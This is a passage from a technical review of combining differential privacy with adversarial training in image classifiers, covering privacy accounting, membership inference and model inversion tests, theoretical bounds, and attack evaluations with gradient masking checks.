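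Suppose a network has one parameter and C = 1. The batch contains 599 X-rays that each contribute +1, and z contributes −1. With a fixed divisor of 600, adding z lowers the result from 599/600 to 598/600, a change of 1/600. With the sampled batch size as the divisor, adding z lowers the result from 599/599 to 598/600, a change of 2/600. The noise is practically the same in both cases, so z's effect is about twice as large relative to the noise when the divisor is the sampled batch size.

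The noise also reveals information about the batch size. Dividing by 600 instead of 599 makes its spread about 0.17% smaller. That difference is too small to detect in one parameter, but in a network with a million parameters, an attacker who knew the other patients' gradients could subtract them and estimate the spread to within about 0.07%, which is enough to make a good guess at the batch size. This is why Wang and colleagues find that the guarantee for this version of DP-SGD weakens as the network grows, whereas the standard guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size.

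So the correction does apply to DP-Adv as written, and to the method of Wu and colleagues, whose update has the same divisor. Its practical effect is less clear. Wang and colleagues showed actual leakage beyond the claimed guarantee in four published implementations, but only on neighbouring datasets of four and five records, because their test is too slow for large ones. In those tests, each record had at least a 50% chance of entering a batch for the versions that divide by the sampled batch size. For this kind of division, the upper bound they calculated on the guarantee for the full MNIST training set stayed close to the standard guarantee. This doesn't prove that the standard ε is right there, because the true guarantee may lie below the bound. But the effect is plausibly small, because random sampling already makes the size of a batch that averages 600 examples vary by about 24, so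 learning that a batch contained 601 reveals very little about z.

An easy remedy is to choose the divisor beforehand and treat it as public. Computing the expected batch size from the exact number of records is not equivalent, because that number also changes when a patient joins. Wang and colleagues found that this version gave noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed, even for a dataset the size of MNIST. They also examined the code of Opacus, Meta's widely used library for DP-SGD, and found that its divisor had changed between versions. Version 0.13.0 divided by the sampled batch size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. They recount an earlier audit on a small dataset in which Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 and the measured leakage was about 2.5.

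Plain DP-SGD with the same divisor has the same gap, so the gap does not make DP-Adv less private than DP-SGD. But because of the gap, a published ε for either method may be somewhat too low.

### Membership inference tests

A proof covers the algorithm but not its code. Only tests on trained networks can catch mistakes in the code, and the tests so far are much weaker than the proof.

Bu and Zhang's evidence that adversarial training makes membership inference easier includes Song, Shokri and Mittal's 2019 study of six defences. The usual explanation is that adversarially trained networks overfit. Their loss tends to be much lower on training images than on new ones, and the attacker exploits that gap.

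Thakkar and colleagues tested whether adding DP-SGD closes it. They trained a small four-layer network in four ways: with no defence, with DP-SGD alone, with adversarial training alone, and with DP-Adv. The privacy budget was ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their attacker guesses that an image was in the training set if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

On CIFAR-10, the attack on the adversarially trained network grew steadily more accurate during training, and after about 100 epochs it was more accurate than the attack on the undefended network. Against DP-SGD alone and DP-Adv, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, the same as random guessing. Both private networks were about as accurate on new images as on their training images, which left the attack little difference to exploit. On Fashion-MNIST, the network trained with adversarial training alone leaked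 less than the undefended network. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that it had not yet started to overfit and that longer training might have changed the result.

These results agree with the proof, but they would probably have looked the same if the proof had been somewhat wrong. If we ignore δ, a guarantee of ε = 3 allows an attacker to be right up to 95% of the time when half of the candidates are members. An attack accuracy close to 50% is so far below this limit that we can't use it to determine whether the true ε is 3 or, say, 5.

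Average accuracy also hides the few people most at risk, as it did in Knolle and colleagues' clinical datasets. Imagine 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and an attacker who correctly names 400 of the members and calls everyone else a non-member. This attacker is right in 10,400 cases out of 20,000, or 52%, which is barely better than guessing, yet 400 patients have had their membership exposed. Researchers therefore prefer to measure the share of members an attack identifies while wrongly naming very few non-members.

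Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, measured this for adversarial training without differential privacy, using a much stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). LiRA also relies on shadow models but compares the scores for each image separately. For each training method, Luo and Li trained 128 large networks on random halves of the data, so each image was in the training set of 64 networks.

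At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 20.29% of the members on CIFAR-10. With around 30,000 members and as many non-members, that means it correctly identified about 6,000 members and mistook about 30 non-members for members. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and far fewer examples of each, it identified 67.23%. TRADES, another form of adversarial training, leaked less, but LiRA still identified 12.07% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 52.60% on CIFAR-100.

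Differential privacy limits the share of members an attack can find to e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 3 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 2%, a tenth of what LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10. If the proof holds and the code is correct, attacks on DP-Adv should stay below this limit.

Thakkar and colleagues didn't use the membership inference test LiRA. Luo and Li combined PGD training with DP-SGD, which greatly reduced accuracy, but they report no LiRA result for the combination. Their noise multiplier of 0.05 was also far too small to give a meaningful ε. Their remedy, DeMem, penalises the variance of the losses within a batch, which reduces the benefit of memorising difficult images. It cut the share of members identified from 20.29% to 12.39% on CIFAR-10, but only from 67.23% to 64.65% on CIFAR-100. DeMem has no privacy guarantee, and adding it to DP-Adv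 would break DP-Adv's proof because the penalty on each image depends on the average loss of the other images in the batch.

Thakkar and colleagues also tried to test the group-privacy objection directly. They treated each class of CIFAR-10 as a group and ran the membership attack on one class at a time, using both clean and altered images. The attack's accuracy stayed between about 50% and 52%, and they took this as evidence that DP-Adv protects groups.

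The per-class test does not measure group privacy, because the attacker still guessed about each class's 5,000 unrelated CIFAR-10 training images one at a time. Group privacy concerns whether an attacker can tell if a whole set of records was in the training data. Testing it would require training networks with and without the set and trying to tell them apart. That would be trivial for an entire class, since a network trained without any cat images could not label cats. The per-class test does show that, on average, no class was much more exposed than the others. But the reviewers were concerned about a different group, the altered versions of a single image. Any extra leakage from those versions would make membership inference on that image easier, so the relevant test is ordinary membership inference, done with a strong attack on the most vulnerable images.

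An audit with a "canary" would come closest to this. The auditor plants one conspicuous example in the training set, such as an image with the wrong label, trains many networks with and without it, and calculates the smallest ε that could explain how well the two groups can be told apart. Modi and colleagues report that the best audits of plain DP-SGD come within about 30% of the proved ε. DP-SGD therefore leaks nearly as much as its guarantee allows when the attacker is strong enough, so a network "as private as DP-SGD" shouldn't be expected to hold every attacker to 50%.

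If an audit of DP-Adv found an ε above the claimed one, it would reveal a mistake, such as a batch normalization layer left in the model. A low audited ε would be only weak evidence of privacy. Modi and colleagues brought the audited ε close to zero just by filtering out likely canaries during training, without changing the proved ε. They concede that better attacks may find leaks that existing ones missed.

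### Model inversion

Membership inference is about single records. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what a class looks like, which in face recognition means a particular person's face. Two studies from one group at Dartmouth College suggest that robustness may make model inversion easier.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, compared undefended face classifiers with classifiers that used three kinds of defence against inversion attacks, which try to reconstruct training images. They found that the networks' accuracy on clean and attacked images predicted almost perfectly how often the reconstructions succeeded, and that more robust networks leaked more. They attribute this to robust networks relying on features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, while fragile networks rely on patterns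 that mean nothing to people. When they trained networks to use the fragile patterns, the reconstruction success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%.

It is hard to argue that adversarial training protects faces from reconstruction, because the measured effect reverses when a different classifier is used to judge the attack. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) reports tests of a standard attack, which counts as successful when a separate classifier recognises the reconstructed face. By this measure, the attack first appeared to succeed on 82% of faces with an undefended network and only 43% with a strongly adversarially trained one. When an adversarially trained classifier judged the same images, the figures were 46% and 90%. Smith and colleagues don't treat either classifier's judgments as the truth.

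Neither study included DP-SGD, so we don't know how well DP-Adv would resist inversion, and its ε may not be a reliable guide. A face classifier usually learns each person from many photographs, and a guarantee for one photograph is much weaker for a group of fifty. Inversion also doesn't seem to depend on memorising individual records. Torp and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised nearly all of them, and the attack failed to reconstruct recognisable faces from it. The risk is lower for the hospital than for a company that trains a face recogniser, because the hospital's classes are diagnoses. A reconstruction of "collapsed lung" would probably look like a typical case and not like any one patient's X-ray.

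## Mathematical analyses of learning that is both private and robust

DP-Adv has the same ε as plain DP-SGD, but a network that must be both private and robust may still need more X-rays or more training steps, or lose more accuracy. Researchers have studied these effects in models far simpler than a medical image classifier, mostly ones with a flat boundary between two classes. Some results indicate that privacy and robustness conflict, while others suggest that DP-SGD can make a classifier more robust.

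### How many examples are needed

A halfspace is a linear classifier, like the earlier three-feature one, that predicts +1 or −1 from the sign of an input's score. In *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces*, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) asked how many training examples a learner needs to find a good one. They assume that every input has length at most 1 and that some halfspace classifies every input correctly even after any l2 alteration of size γ. The learner has to find a classifier that withstands alterations of size 0.9γ on nearly all inputs.

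The table leaves out constants and logarithms and applies when the number of features d is at least 1/γ². The last column shows only how the requirements compare.

| Requirement | Examples needed | With γ = 0.1 and d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Private only | 1/γ² | 100 |
| Both, with δ > 0 | √d / γ | 1,000 |
| Both, with δ = 0 | d | 10,000 |

Noise explains much of the difference. Suppose the ideal weight vector has length 1 and private training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each of its 10,000 weights. The noise changes the score of an input of length 1 by only about 0.03, so an input that scored 0.1 usually stays on the right side of the boundary. But the noise vector has length 3, so the weight vector becomes about 3.2 times as long. An input's distance from the boundary is its score divided by that length, so the distance falls from 0.1 to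 about 0.03. The classifier is still accurate, but an attacker can now change its prediction with an alteration about a third as large. More training examples help because they strengthen the signal relative to the noise.

Ghazi and colleagues use a different proof for δ = 0. They construct a set of learning problems, exponentially many in d, such that no classifier is robust on more than one of them. Replacing all n training records can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^(2εn). So a learner that usually succeeds on every problem must, even when given data from one of them, have some minimum probability of outputting a robust classifier for each of the others. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so n must be at least proportional to d/ε.

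When robustness isn't required, privacy can make learning only slightly harder. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) covers data that no halfspace fits perfectly. In the three settings it analyses, the number of extra examples needed for privacy matches the number needed to learn without privacy.

These results do not prove that DP-Adv needs more examples. DP-SGD has δ > 0, and for δ > 0 the √d/γ minimum is proven only for learners that must output a halfspace. For learners that may output something else, such as a neural network, the proven minimum is 1/γ², the same as for privacy or robustness alone. Ghazi and colleagues list this gap and l∞ attacks as open questions.

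### How fast training converges

*Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (Hayes, Balle and Kumar, 2022) instead studies the speed of training. It analyses logistic regression, which fits a halfspace by gradient descent on the logistic loss. Inputs again have length at most 1, and every training input lies at least a distance μ, the margin, from the boundary of the best halfspace.

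In this setting, nobody needs PGD to find the worst l2 attack. It moves the input straight towards the boundary and lowers the score in favour of the correct class by γ‖θ‖, so the adversarial loss is

log(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx + γ‖θ‖)).

For private training, Hayes and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of the average gradient. They assume that the clipping norm is too large for clipping to have any effect. After t steps of ordinary training with learning rate η, the loss is at most

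A · [ ((log t / μ)² + 1) / (2ηt) + log(1 + 1/t) ], where A = 2 − η/4.

The other three bounds modify this one:

- **Adversarial training** replaces μ with μ − γ, the 1 beside the squared logarithm with (1 + γ)², and A with A′ = 2 − η(1 + γ)²/4 − 2γ/μ.
- **Private training** adds ds² beside that same 1, and adds ηds² to the whole bound.
- **Training with both** makes both sets of changes.

(The paper's summary table leaves an η out of one denominator, and the version here follows its proofs.)

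The margin appears because the weights need a length of about log t / μ to bring the loss on every example down to about 1/t. An attack reduces the margin by γ, so the weights have to be longer. The term ds² is the expected squared length of the noise vector, and altering the inputs does not change it. The effects of attack size and noise therefore combine almost independently, interacting only where A′ multiplies ds².

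Dimension makes a large difference. The bounds below use the settings from the paper's example (η = 0.1, μ = 1, γ = 0.1 and s = 0.25).

| Training | Bound after 100 steps | Bound after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.085 |
| Adversarial | 2.44 | 0.094 |
| Private, d = 10 | 2.34 | 0.148 |
| Both, d = 10 | 2.56 | 0.157 |
| Private, d = 1,000 | 14.63 | 6.40 |
| Both, d = 1,000 | 14.22 | 6.40 |

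A classifier that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69, so the private bounds for d = 1,000 guarantee nothing useful. Most of the bound after 10,000 steps is the term ηds², which is 6.25 however long training lasts. But s = 0.25 is far more noise than in the earlier DP-SGD example with a batch of 600, where the noise in the average gradient was under 0.007 per coordinate. At that level, ηds² is only about 0.004 for 1,000 features.

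Hayes and colleagues report that the gap between the adversarial and ordinary bounds closes with training, and that in private training it grows with dimension. The first claim matches the table, where the gap without privacy falls from 0.23 to 0.009. The second holds only for the absolute size of the gap. Subtracting one private bound from the other cancels the large shared term ηds² and leaves ds²(A′ − A), which is negative. As d grows, the gap therefore narrows and then reverses. With 1,000 features and 100 steps, the adversarial bound is 0.41 below the ordinary one.

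An attack can't lower the loss of a given classifier, so this reversal probably comes from loose bounds, which the paper does not claim are tight. The formulas therefore don't establish that adding robustness hurts performance more in private training when the dimension is high. However, Hayes and colleagues' MNIST networks had a larger gap with privacy than without.

The claim that the gap closes with training also relies on an unstated assumption that the noise stays fixed as the number of steps grows, which steadily weakens the privacy guarantee. To keep the same ε, the trainer would have to increase s² roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The term with ds² divided by t would then stop shrinking, and ηds² would keep growing.

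An appendix to the paper covers the case where noise is scaled to the largest possible gradient norm instead of a clipping norm. An l2 attack can increase an input's norm from 1 to 1 + γ, which raises the largest possible gradient norm by the same factor, so private adversarial training needs noise with a standard deviation 1 + γ times as large. DP-Adv avoids this extra noise by clipping gradients.

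### The curvature argument

Hayes and colleagues give a second reason why the combination should be difficult, based on the sharpness of the loss minimum. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply when the parameters move slightly, and they take sharpness as a sign that the classifier will do worse on new data.

For logistic regression with adversarial loss, they calculate that the curvature at the optimal weights θ* is

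γ / (2‖θ*‖)

in every direction perpendicular to θ*, and zero along θ* itself. With γ = 0.1 and weights of length 2, the curvature is 0.025. Doubling the attack size or halving the length of the weights doubles it. Clipping limits how long the weights can grow, so they conclude that a smaller clipping norm makes the minimum sharper.

A serious weakness of the derivation is that it considers a single input x and finds the optimum by setting the gradient to zero, which is possible only if ‖x‖ = γ. An attack of that size could erase the input completely. The convergence bounds in the same paper assume attacks smaller than half the margin. In that case no finite optimum exists, because lengthening a weight vector that points in the right direction always lowers the loss. At best, the formula is a rough guide to how attack size and weight length affect curvature.

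The paper also tests the idea by training 2,500 logistic regression models on MNIST with different attack sizes and clipping norms. Small attacks and large clipping norms gave the flattest solutions, and flatter solutions tended to have higher test accuracy. Another 2,500 models trained with privacy noise showed a similar pattern, with sharper solutions at smaller ε. The correlation therefore exists, at least for this simple model, although the formula does not properly explain it.

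### How clipping could improve robustness

Bu and Zhang found a case in which DP-SGD might help against attacks even without adversarial training. In their model, the two classes are equally common but one is more spread out. Each of the d features averages +a in the positive class and −a in the negative class. Its standard deviation is v in the negative class and K times as large, with K > 1, in the positive class. The classifier predicts +1 when

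x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d + b > 0,

and training learns only the intercept b. Fixing the weights at 1 is less arbitrary than it looks. All the features are alike, so the best linear classifier weights them equally with or without an attack, and only the best intercept changes.

For two features with a = 1, v = 0.2 and K = 4, the sum averages −2 in the negative class and +2 in the positive class, with standard deviations of about 0.28 and 1.13. The most accurate intercept, b₀, is 1.09, which puts the boundary at −1.09, fairly close to the compact negative class. If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, a typical negative input can move from −2 to −1 and cross the boundary. The best intercept against this attack is 0.41, which moves the boundary to −0.41, farther from the negative class.

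| Intercept | Error without attack | Error under attack, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (most accurate) | 0.2% | 33% |
| 0.41 (most robust at γ = 0.5) | 0.8% | 6% |

The best intercept b_γ against an attack of size γ decreases steadily as γ grows. A training method that stops at an intercept somewhat below b₀ therefore loses a little accuracy for a possibly large gain in robustness.

Clipping could have this effect because it removes differences in gradient size. Ordinary training gives more influence to inputs that the classifier gets badly wrong. At the robust intercept, more of those inputs come from the widely spread positive class, and their gradients push b back up towards b₀. Suppose 100 positive inputs push b up with an average force of 0.3 and 100 negative inputs push it down with an average force of 0.2, for a net upward push of 10. If all these gradients are longer than 0.1 and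 DP-SGD clips them to 0.1, the two sides cancel and b stays where it is.

The weak point is that the two sides would then cancel at any other intercept too. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, describe this problem in a logistic regression with one parameter. They call it a "lazy region", a range in which the parameter stops moving even though the true gradient isn't zero. Clipping can therefore remove the force that drives b towards b₀ without creating one that pulls it to a robust value. (The argument also ignores the privacy noise, which adds variation but no average push.)

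Bu and Zhang prove two main results about b_DP, the intercept that private training produces:

1. If b_DP < b₀, there is some attack size at which the private classifier is the most robust of all linear classifiers.
2. If b_γ < b_DP < b₀ for a given attack size γ, and (K² + 1)γ / (2K) < |a − γ| + |a|, the private classifier is more robust to that attack than the most accurate classifier. Any intercept with better natural accuracy than b_DP then has worse robust accuracy.

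The first result is weaker than it sounds. As γ grows, b_γ passes through every value below b₀, so any intercept below b₀, even one picked at random, is the best one for some attack size. That size may be too small or too large to matter. The second result is more useful, and its condition on γ is mild. With K = 4 and a = 1, it covers attacks of size up to 0.64. Both results also hold for l2 attacks if γ/√d replaces γ.

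Neither result proves that private training stops below b₀. Bu and Zhang tested this experimentally and found that training settled close to the best intercept for γ = 0.075. They used ε = 15, a looser guarantee than even most deep-learning practitioners accept.

### A bound for two-layer networks

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) analyses a small convolutional network and concludes that DP-SGD makes it easier to fool. The analysis doesn't cover adversarial training either. Each input consists of two patches, one with a feature that identifies the class and one with random noise. The first layer has m neurons for each class, which process both patches, and the second layer is fixed.

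After T steps, the adversarial loss is at most the paper's bound on ordinary test loss plus a term of order

γ · d^(1 − 1/p) · [ TC/m + s√(Td)/m + s₀√d ].

Here p specifies the norm that limits the attack (2 for l2, infinity for l∞), s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the average gradient, and s₀ is the standard deviation of the random starting weights. In the proof, the learning rate multiplies the first two terms in the brackets, but it does not appear in the theorem.

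An attack can change a neuron's response by at most the length of the attack times the length of the neuron's weights, so the proof bounds the length of the weights. In the worst case, the clipped gradients all point the same way, and their total length grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. The noise changes direction at random, so its total length grows only as √T if the amount of noise per step is fixed. But keeping the same privacy budget over four times as many steps requires about twice as much noise in each step, so the noise term roughly quadruples.

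A growing upper bound does not prove that the loss grows. The term TC/m would keep rising even if the true gradients had shrunk almost to zero and the weights had stopped moving. The bound is also loose because its factor d^(1 − 1/p) equals √d for l2 attacks and d for l∞ attacks, whereas the standard inequalities between norms give 1 and √d. For an input with 50,000 features, that alone makes the added term more than 200 times larger than necessary.

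Xu and Chen also prove a *lower* bound, but only on the expected ordinary loss. The bound rises with the variance of the privacy noise. An attack can't reduce the loss, so the bound also holds for adversarial loss. Enough noise will therefore hurt the network under attack, but the theorem doesn't show that noise widens the gap between ordinary and adversarial loss.

The results also rest on several assumptions:

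- The class features are much stronger than the random noise in the patches, which is at least as strong as the privacy noise.
- Every batch contains at least a fixed share of the training data.
- The learning rate is small.
- The loss on every test example always stays above some positive constant.

The first assumption limits how long training can last. At a fixed privacy budget, the noise per step rises with the number of steps. Once it exceeds the patch noise, the theorem no longer applies. Xu and Chen say their result applies to moderate dimensions, and they cite another 2026 analysis, by Shi and colleagues, which found that privacy noise can help two-layer networks generalise when the dimension is very high.

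They tested the role of feature strength by adding borders to MNIST images and shrinking them back to their original size, which made the digits smaller and their features weaker. With ε = 3 and a border ratio of 75%, natural accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 95% to 1%. But all the networks in this test were private, so the test can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller digits.

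### Why the analyses disagree

The advice on clipping norms looks contradictory. Hayes and colleagues warn that a small C leads to sharp minima, while Bu and Zhang recommend a small C together with a large learning rate. The learning rate resolves most of the conflict. When DP-SGD clips every gradient, one step is

θ ← θ − (ηC/B) · (sum of gradients scaled to length 1 + σ · standard Gaussian noise).

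When DP-SGD clips every gradient, the clipping norm C and the learning rate η affect training only through their product ηC. For example, if every gradient is longer than 1, training with C = 0.1 and η = 1 is identical to training with C = 1 and η = 0.1. Bu and colleagues prove that this equivalence is exact for a version of DP-SGD that rescales every gradient, and it holds approximately for standard clipping with a small C.

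If C is reduced from 1 to 0.1 and η stays at 0.1, then 1,000 steps without noise can move the weights a distance of at most 10 instead of 100. A small C therefore keeps the weights short at a fixed learning rate, but a larger learning rate can cancel this out. Hayes and colleagues describe varying the attack size and clipping norm across their 2,500 models, but not the learning rate. Some of the sharp, inaccurate solutions at small C may therefore come from models that had not trained for long enough.

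Cresswell makes a related argument for the pessimistic view. Clipping and noise slow convergence, which leaves the decision boundary less smooth and the model easier to fool. A larger learning rate can make up for the part of the slowdown that comes from shorter gradients, but it multiplies the noise by the same amount.

The product rule does not always hold. Bu and colleagues found that DP-SGD-style clipping shortened every gradient when they trained the language model GPT-2 on a text-generation task, but only about 20–60% of gradients on average in several text-classification tasks. When some gradients stay below C, changing C also changes how much influence each example has. Bu and Zhang rely on this second effect of clipping. Hayes and colleagues assume that clipping never happens, so their convergence bounds do not include it. With optimisers such as Adam, a small C has almost no effect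 on step length because the optimiser's own rescaling cancels it out.

The length of the weights also has opposite effects in these analyses. Long weights are good in the curvature formula because they make the minimum flatter, but bad in the bound of Xu and Chen because they amplify an attack. Neither the formula nor the bound reliably measures robust accuracy. Multiplying all the weights of a halfspace by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, with or without an attack, yet it divides the value of the curvature formula by ten and multiplies a bound based on weight length by ten. The robust accuracy of a halfspace depends on the score divided by the length of the weights, which is the quantity Ghazi and colleagues analyze.

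The main difference is how many parameters receive noise. In the halfspace problem and the convergence bounds, private training adds noise to all d weights, and an attacker can exploit every noisy direction. In Bu and Zhang's model, the weights are fixed and only one number receives noise, so this kind of damage can't occur, whatever the dimension. They argue that their theory also fits networks in which private training changes only the final layer. But a final layer with 512 inputs and 10 outputs has 5,120 weights and 10 intercepts, all of which receive noise.

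## Attack tests on models trained with DP-SGD alone

The theory leaves open whether DP-SGD alone makes a network easier or harder to fool, so researchers have attacked trained networks to test it. These tests also matter for DP-Adv, because the benefit of adding adversarial training can be judged only against a network trained with DP-SGD alone. Suppose that under some attack an ordinary network classifies 80% of images correctly, a DP-SGD network 61% and a DP-Adv network 75%. DP-Adv scores five points below the ordinary network, but a hospital that must protect its patients' privacy can't use the ordinary network. For the hospital, adversarial training raises accuracy under attack by 14 points.

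### The first tests

The 80% and 61% figures come from *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained the same small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD, then attacked both versions with 40 steps of PGD. The private version used σ = 1.3 and C = 1 and had an ε below 5.

| Attack size γ (l∞) | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
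| 0 (no attack) | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The gap grows from under 3 points without an attack to almost 20 at γ = 0.1, so the private network's lower natural accuracy can't explain all of it. The row for 0.1 is the most trustworthy, since raising the number of steps from 30 to 40 hardly changed it. At γ = 0.2, the same increase lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 15.8% to 10.2%, so the attack had not yet converged.

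The private network also coped badly with image changes that weren't attacks. Across 31 kinds of corruption applied to MNIST images, such as blur and fog, its accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. When only the brightness changed, the private network scored 27.6% and the ordinary one 96.7%. The brightness result should concern the hospital more than the PGD results, because exposure varies between X-ray machines.

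The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker. Natural accuracy was 81.3% without privacy and 70.1% with it, a gap Tursynbek and colleagues thought too large for a comparison under attack to be informative. They instead estimated each image's distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes, and found that DP-SGD shortened this distance by about 11%. Something is wrong with these estimates, though, because the average distance for the ordinary network is 0.268 in the l∞ norm and 0.178 in the l2 norm, and an alteration's l2 norm can never be smaller than its l∞ norm.

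At larger clipping norms C, however, accuracy under FGSM levelled off as γ grew, and it levelled off at a higher value when C was larger. Tursynbek and colleagues interpreted this as privacy and robustness improving together, perhaps because more noise helps training escape poor solutions, but they showed it only for FGSM.

### What a plateau under PGD can hide

Boenisch and colleagues checked that result with stronger and more varied attacks. They also used MNIST and trained two small convolutional networks, a version of LeNet (a classic design for reading digits) and a custom one. They trained each with noise multipliers from 0 to 3 and clipping norms from 1 to 10, for 50 epochs at the same learning rate. For every trained network, they attacked 1,000 test images that it had classified correctly, so their success rates exclude errors on unmodified images, unlike the accuracies in the table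 above.

Under PGD, every private LeNet was easier to fool than the ordinary one, but the custom network with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 3 was at least as robust as its ordinary version. When the custom network was trained with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the attack's success rate at γ = 0.3 stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. It also plateaued at larger γ.

Boenisch and colleagues raised γ to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey, and the network gives that grey image a single label. With ten classes of roughly equal size, only about one image in ten could keep its correct label. If the success rate plateaus well below 90% at this γ, the remaining images cannot all be safe, and the attack has failed to find alterations that exist.

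Two further attacks showed the same weakness. The Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the shortest alteration, in the l2 norm, that changes the prediction. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( Z_y(x′) − largest other Z(x′), −k ),

where Z are the network's raw class scores, before it converts them to probabilities, y is the correct class, k sets how decisively the wrong class must win, and a search finds a suitable weight c. (This is the version that accepts any wrong class.) Against the ordinary custom network it needed alterations of length 1.20, apparently an average, to fool the network on every image. With σ = 2 and C = 10, one of the plateau settings, 0.29 was enough.

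The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label and no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the prediction wrong. The table gives its success rate within an l2 limit of 1 after 25,000 steps. The third column, σC, is the size of the privacy noise.

| σ | C | σC | LeNet | Custom network |
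|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | – | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 40.9% | 26.0% |
| 1.3 | 3 | 3.9 | 41.3% | 26.6% |
| 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 13 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

The two plateau settings are among the easiest to fool. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that private networks are generally less robust, but the order of the rows suggests a narrower conclusion. Vulnerability rises with σC, while the privacy guarantee depends on σ and not on C. The four rows with σ = 1.3 have the same ε, but the attack's success rate ranges from 21.6% to 86.9% of images. More than doubling σ at C = 1 makes the guarantee much stronger and raises the success rate by only about four percentage points.

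The fixed learning rate probably explains this. At η = 0.05 and a batch size of 250, the noise alone would typically move each weight by 0.03 over 12,000 steps when σC = 1.3, and by 0.66 when σC = 30. A lower learning rate at C = 10 would have avoided much of this movement without changing ε. Clipping without noise, even at C = 10, left the custom network about as robust as ordinary training did.

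These tests show that badly tuned private training can ruin a network's robustness, but they are weaker evidence that privacy itself does. At C = 1, even whether private training helps or hurts depends on the attack size. Within an l2 limit of 2, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 83.2% of images for the ordinary custom network and 70.9% for the private one with σ = 1.3. *SoK* (2023), a review of how one defence affects other risks, also notes that the outcome depends on such settings, and Bu and Zhang found settings at which private networks resist PGD without adversarial training.

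Boenisch and colleagues also tested whether alterations designed to fool one custom network would fool another. Alterations made on the ordinary network transferred well to private ones, and less well in the other direction. The plateau networks were the most vulnerable to alterations made on other networks. An attacker who can't read the hospital's parameters could therefore train an ordinary network on public X-rays and use it to design alterations.

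### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides a network's weaknesses from attacks that use gradients, and may also explain StoBatch's flat accuracy. The gradients may be missing or numerically wrong, vary at random from one query to the next, or be far too small or too large. A defence can be designed to mask gradients, but training can also mask them by accident.

A model can resist PGD completely and still be easy to fool. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with three features, FGSM with γ = 0.1 lowered an input's score from 0.3 to −0.05. Multiplying all the weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, so the same perturbation still fools the classifier. But the original input's score is now 300, and the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. The gradient of the logistic loss is proportional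 to that probability, so it is zero too, and PGD starting from the input never moves, however many steps it takes and however large γ is.

An attacker who ignores gradients can try all eight ways of raising or lowering the three features by 0.1. One of them gives a score of −50, which changes the prediction.

Something similar may have happened in the private networks, since noise that inflates the weights also inflates the scores. In the custom network's first dense layer, gradients ranged from about −10 to 10 after ordinary training and from −200 to 200 after DP-SGD. The private networks also had more gradients that were exactly zero.

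Boenisch and colleagues list seven properties that a network with useful gradients should have. A network that lacks one of them shows a warning sign:

1. A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
2. An attacker who can only query the network does better than one who can read its parameters.
3. Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
4. An attack with no limit on the alteration still fails on some images.
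5. More steps do not make the attack more successful.
6. A larger γ does not make it more successful either.
7. Alterations made on a similar substitute network work better than alterations made on the network itself.

In most of these cases, an attacker with more freedom does no better, or even does worse, which shouldn't happen. For instance, an attacker who can read the parameters can ignore them, and every alteration allowed at γ = 0.2 is also allowed at γ = 0.3.

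To test whether DP-SGD could be made to produce these signs deliberately, Boenisch and colleagues trained three custom networks with σ = 2, clipping norms of 5, 6 and 7, and 20 to 50 epochs. Natural accuracy stayed fairly high. PGD's success rate levelled off with more steps and with larger γ, the Boundary Attack did as well as PGD or better, and adversarial perturbations transferred unusually well between the networks. Comparing the Boundary Attack with PGD is slightly unfair because the two attacks use different norms.

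The Carlini and Wagner attack is a fairer comparison because it also measures alterations in the l2 norm. It needed alterations of length 1.34 to fool the first of the three networks, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network, so by this measure the private network looked more robust. But the Boundary Attack, limited to a length of 1, fooled the private network on 95.3% of images and the ordinary one on 19.1%. The Carlini and Wagner attack eventually succeeded on every image, so the three networks passed the fourth check. On the third network, some of the altered images were entirely black.

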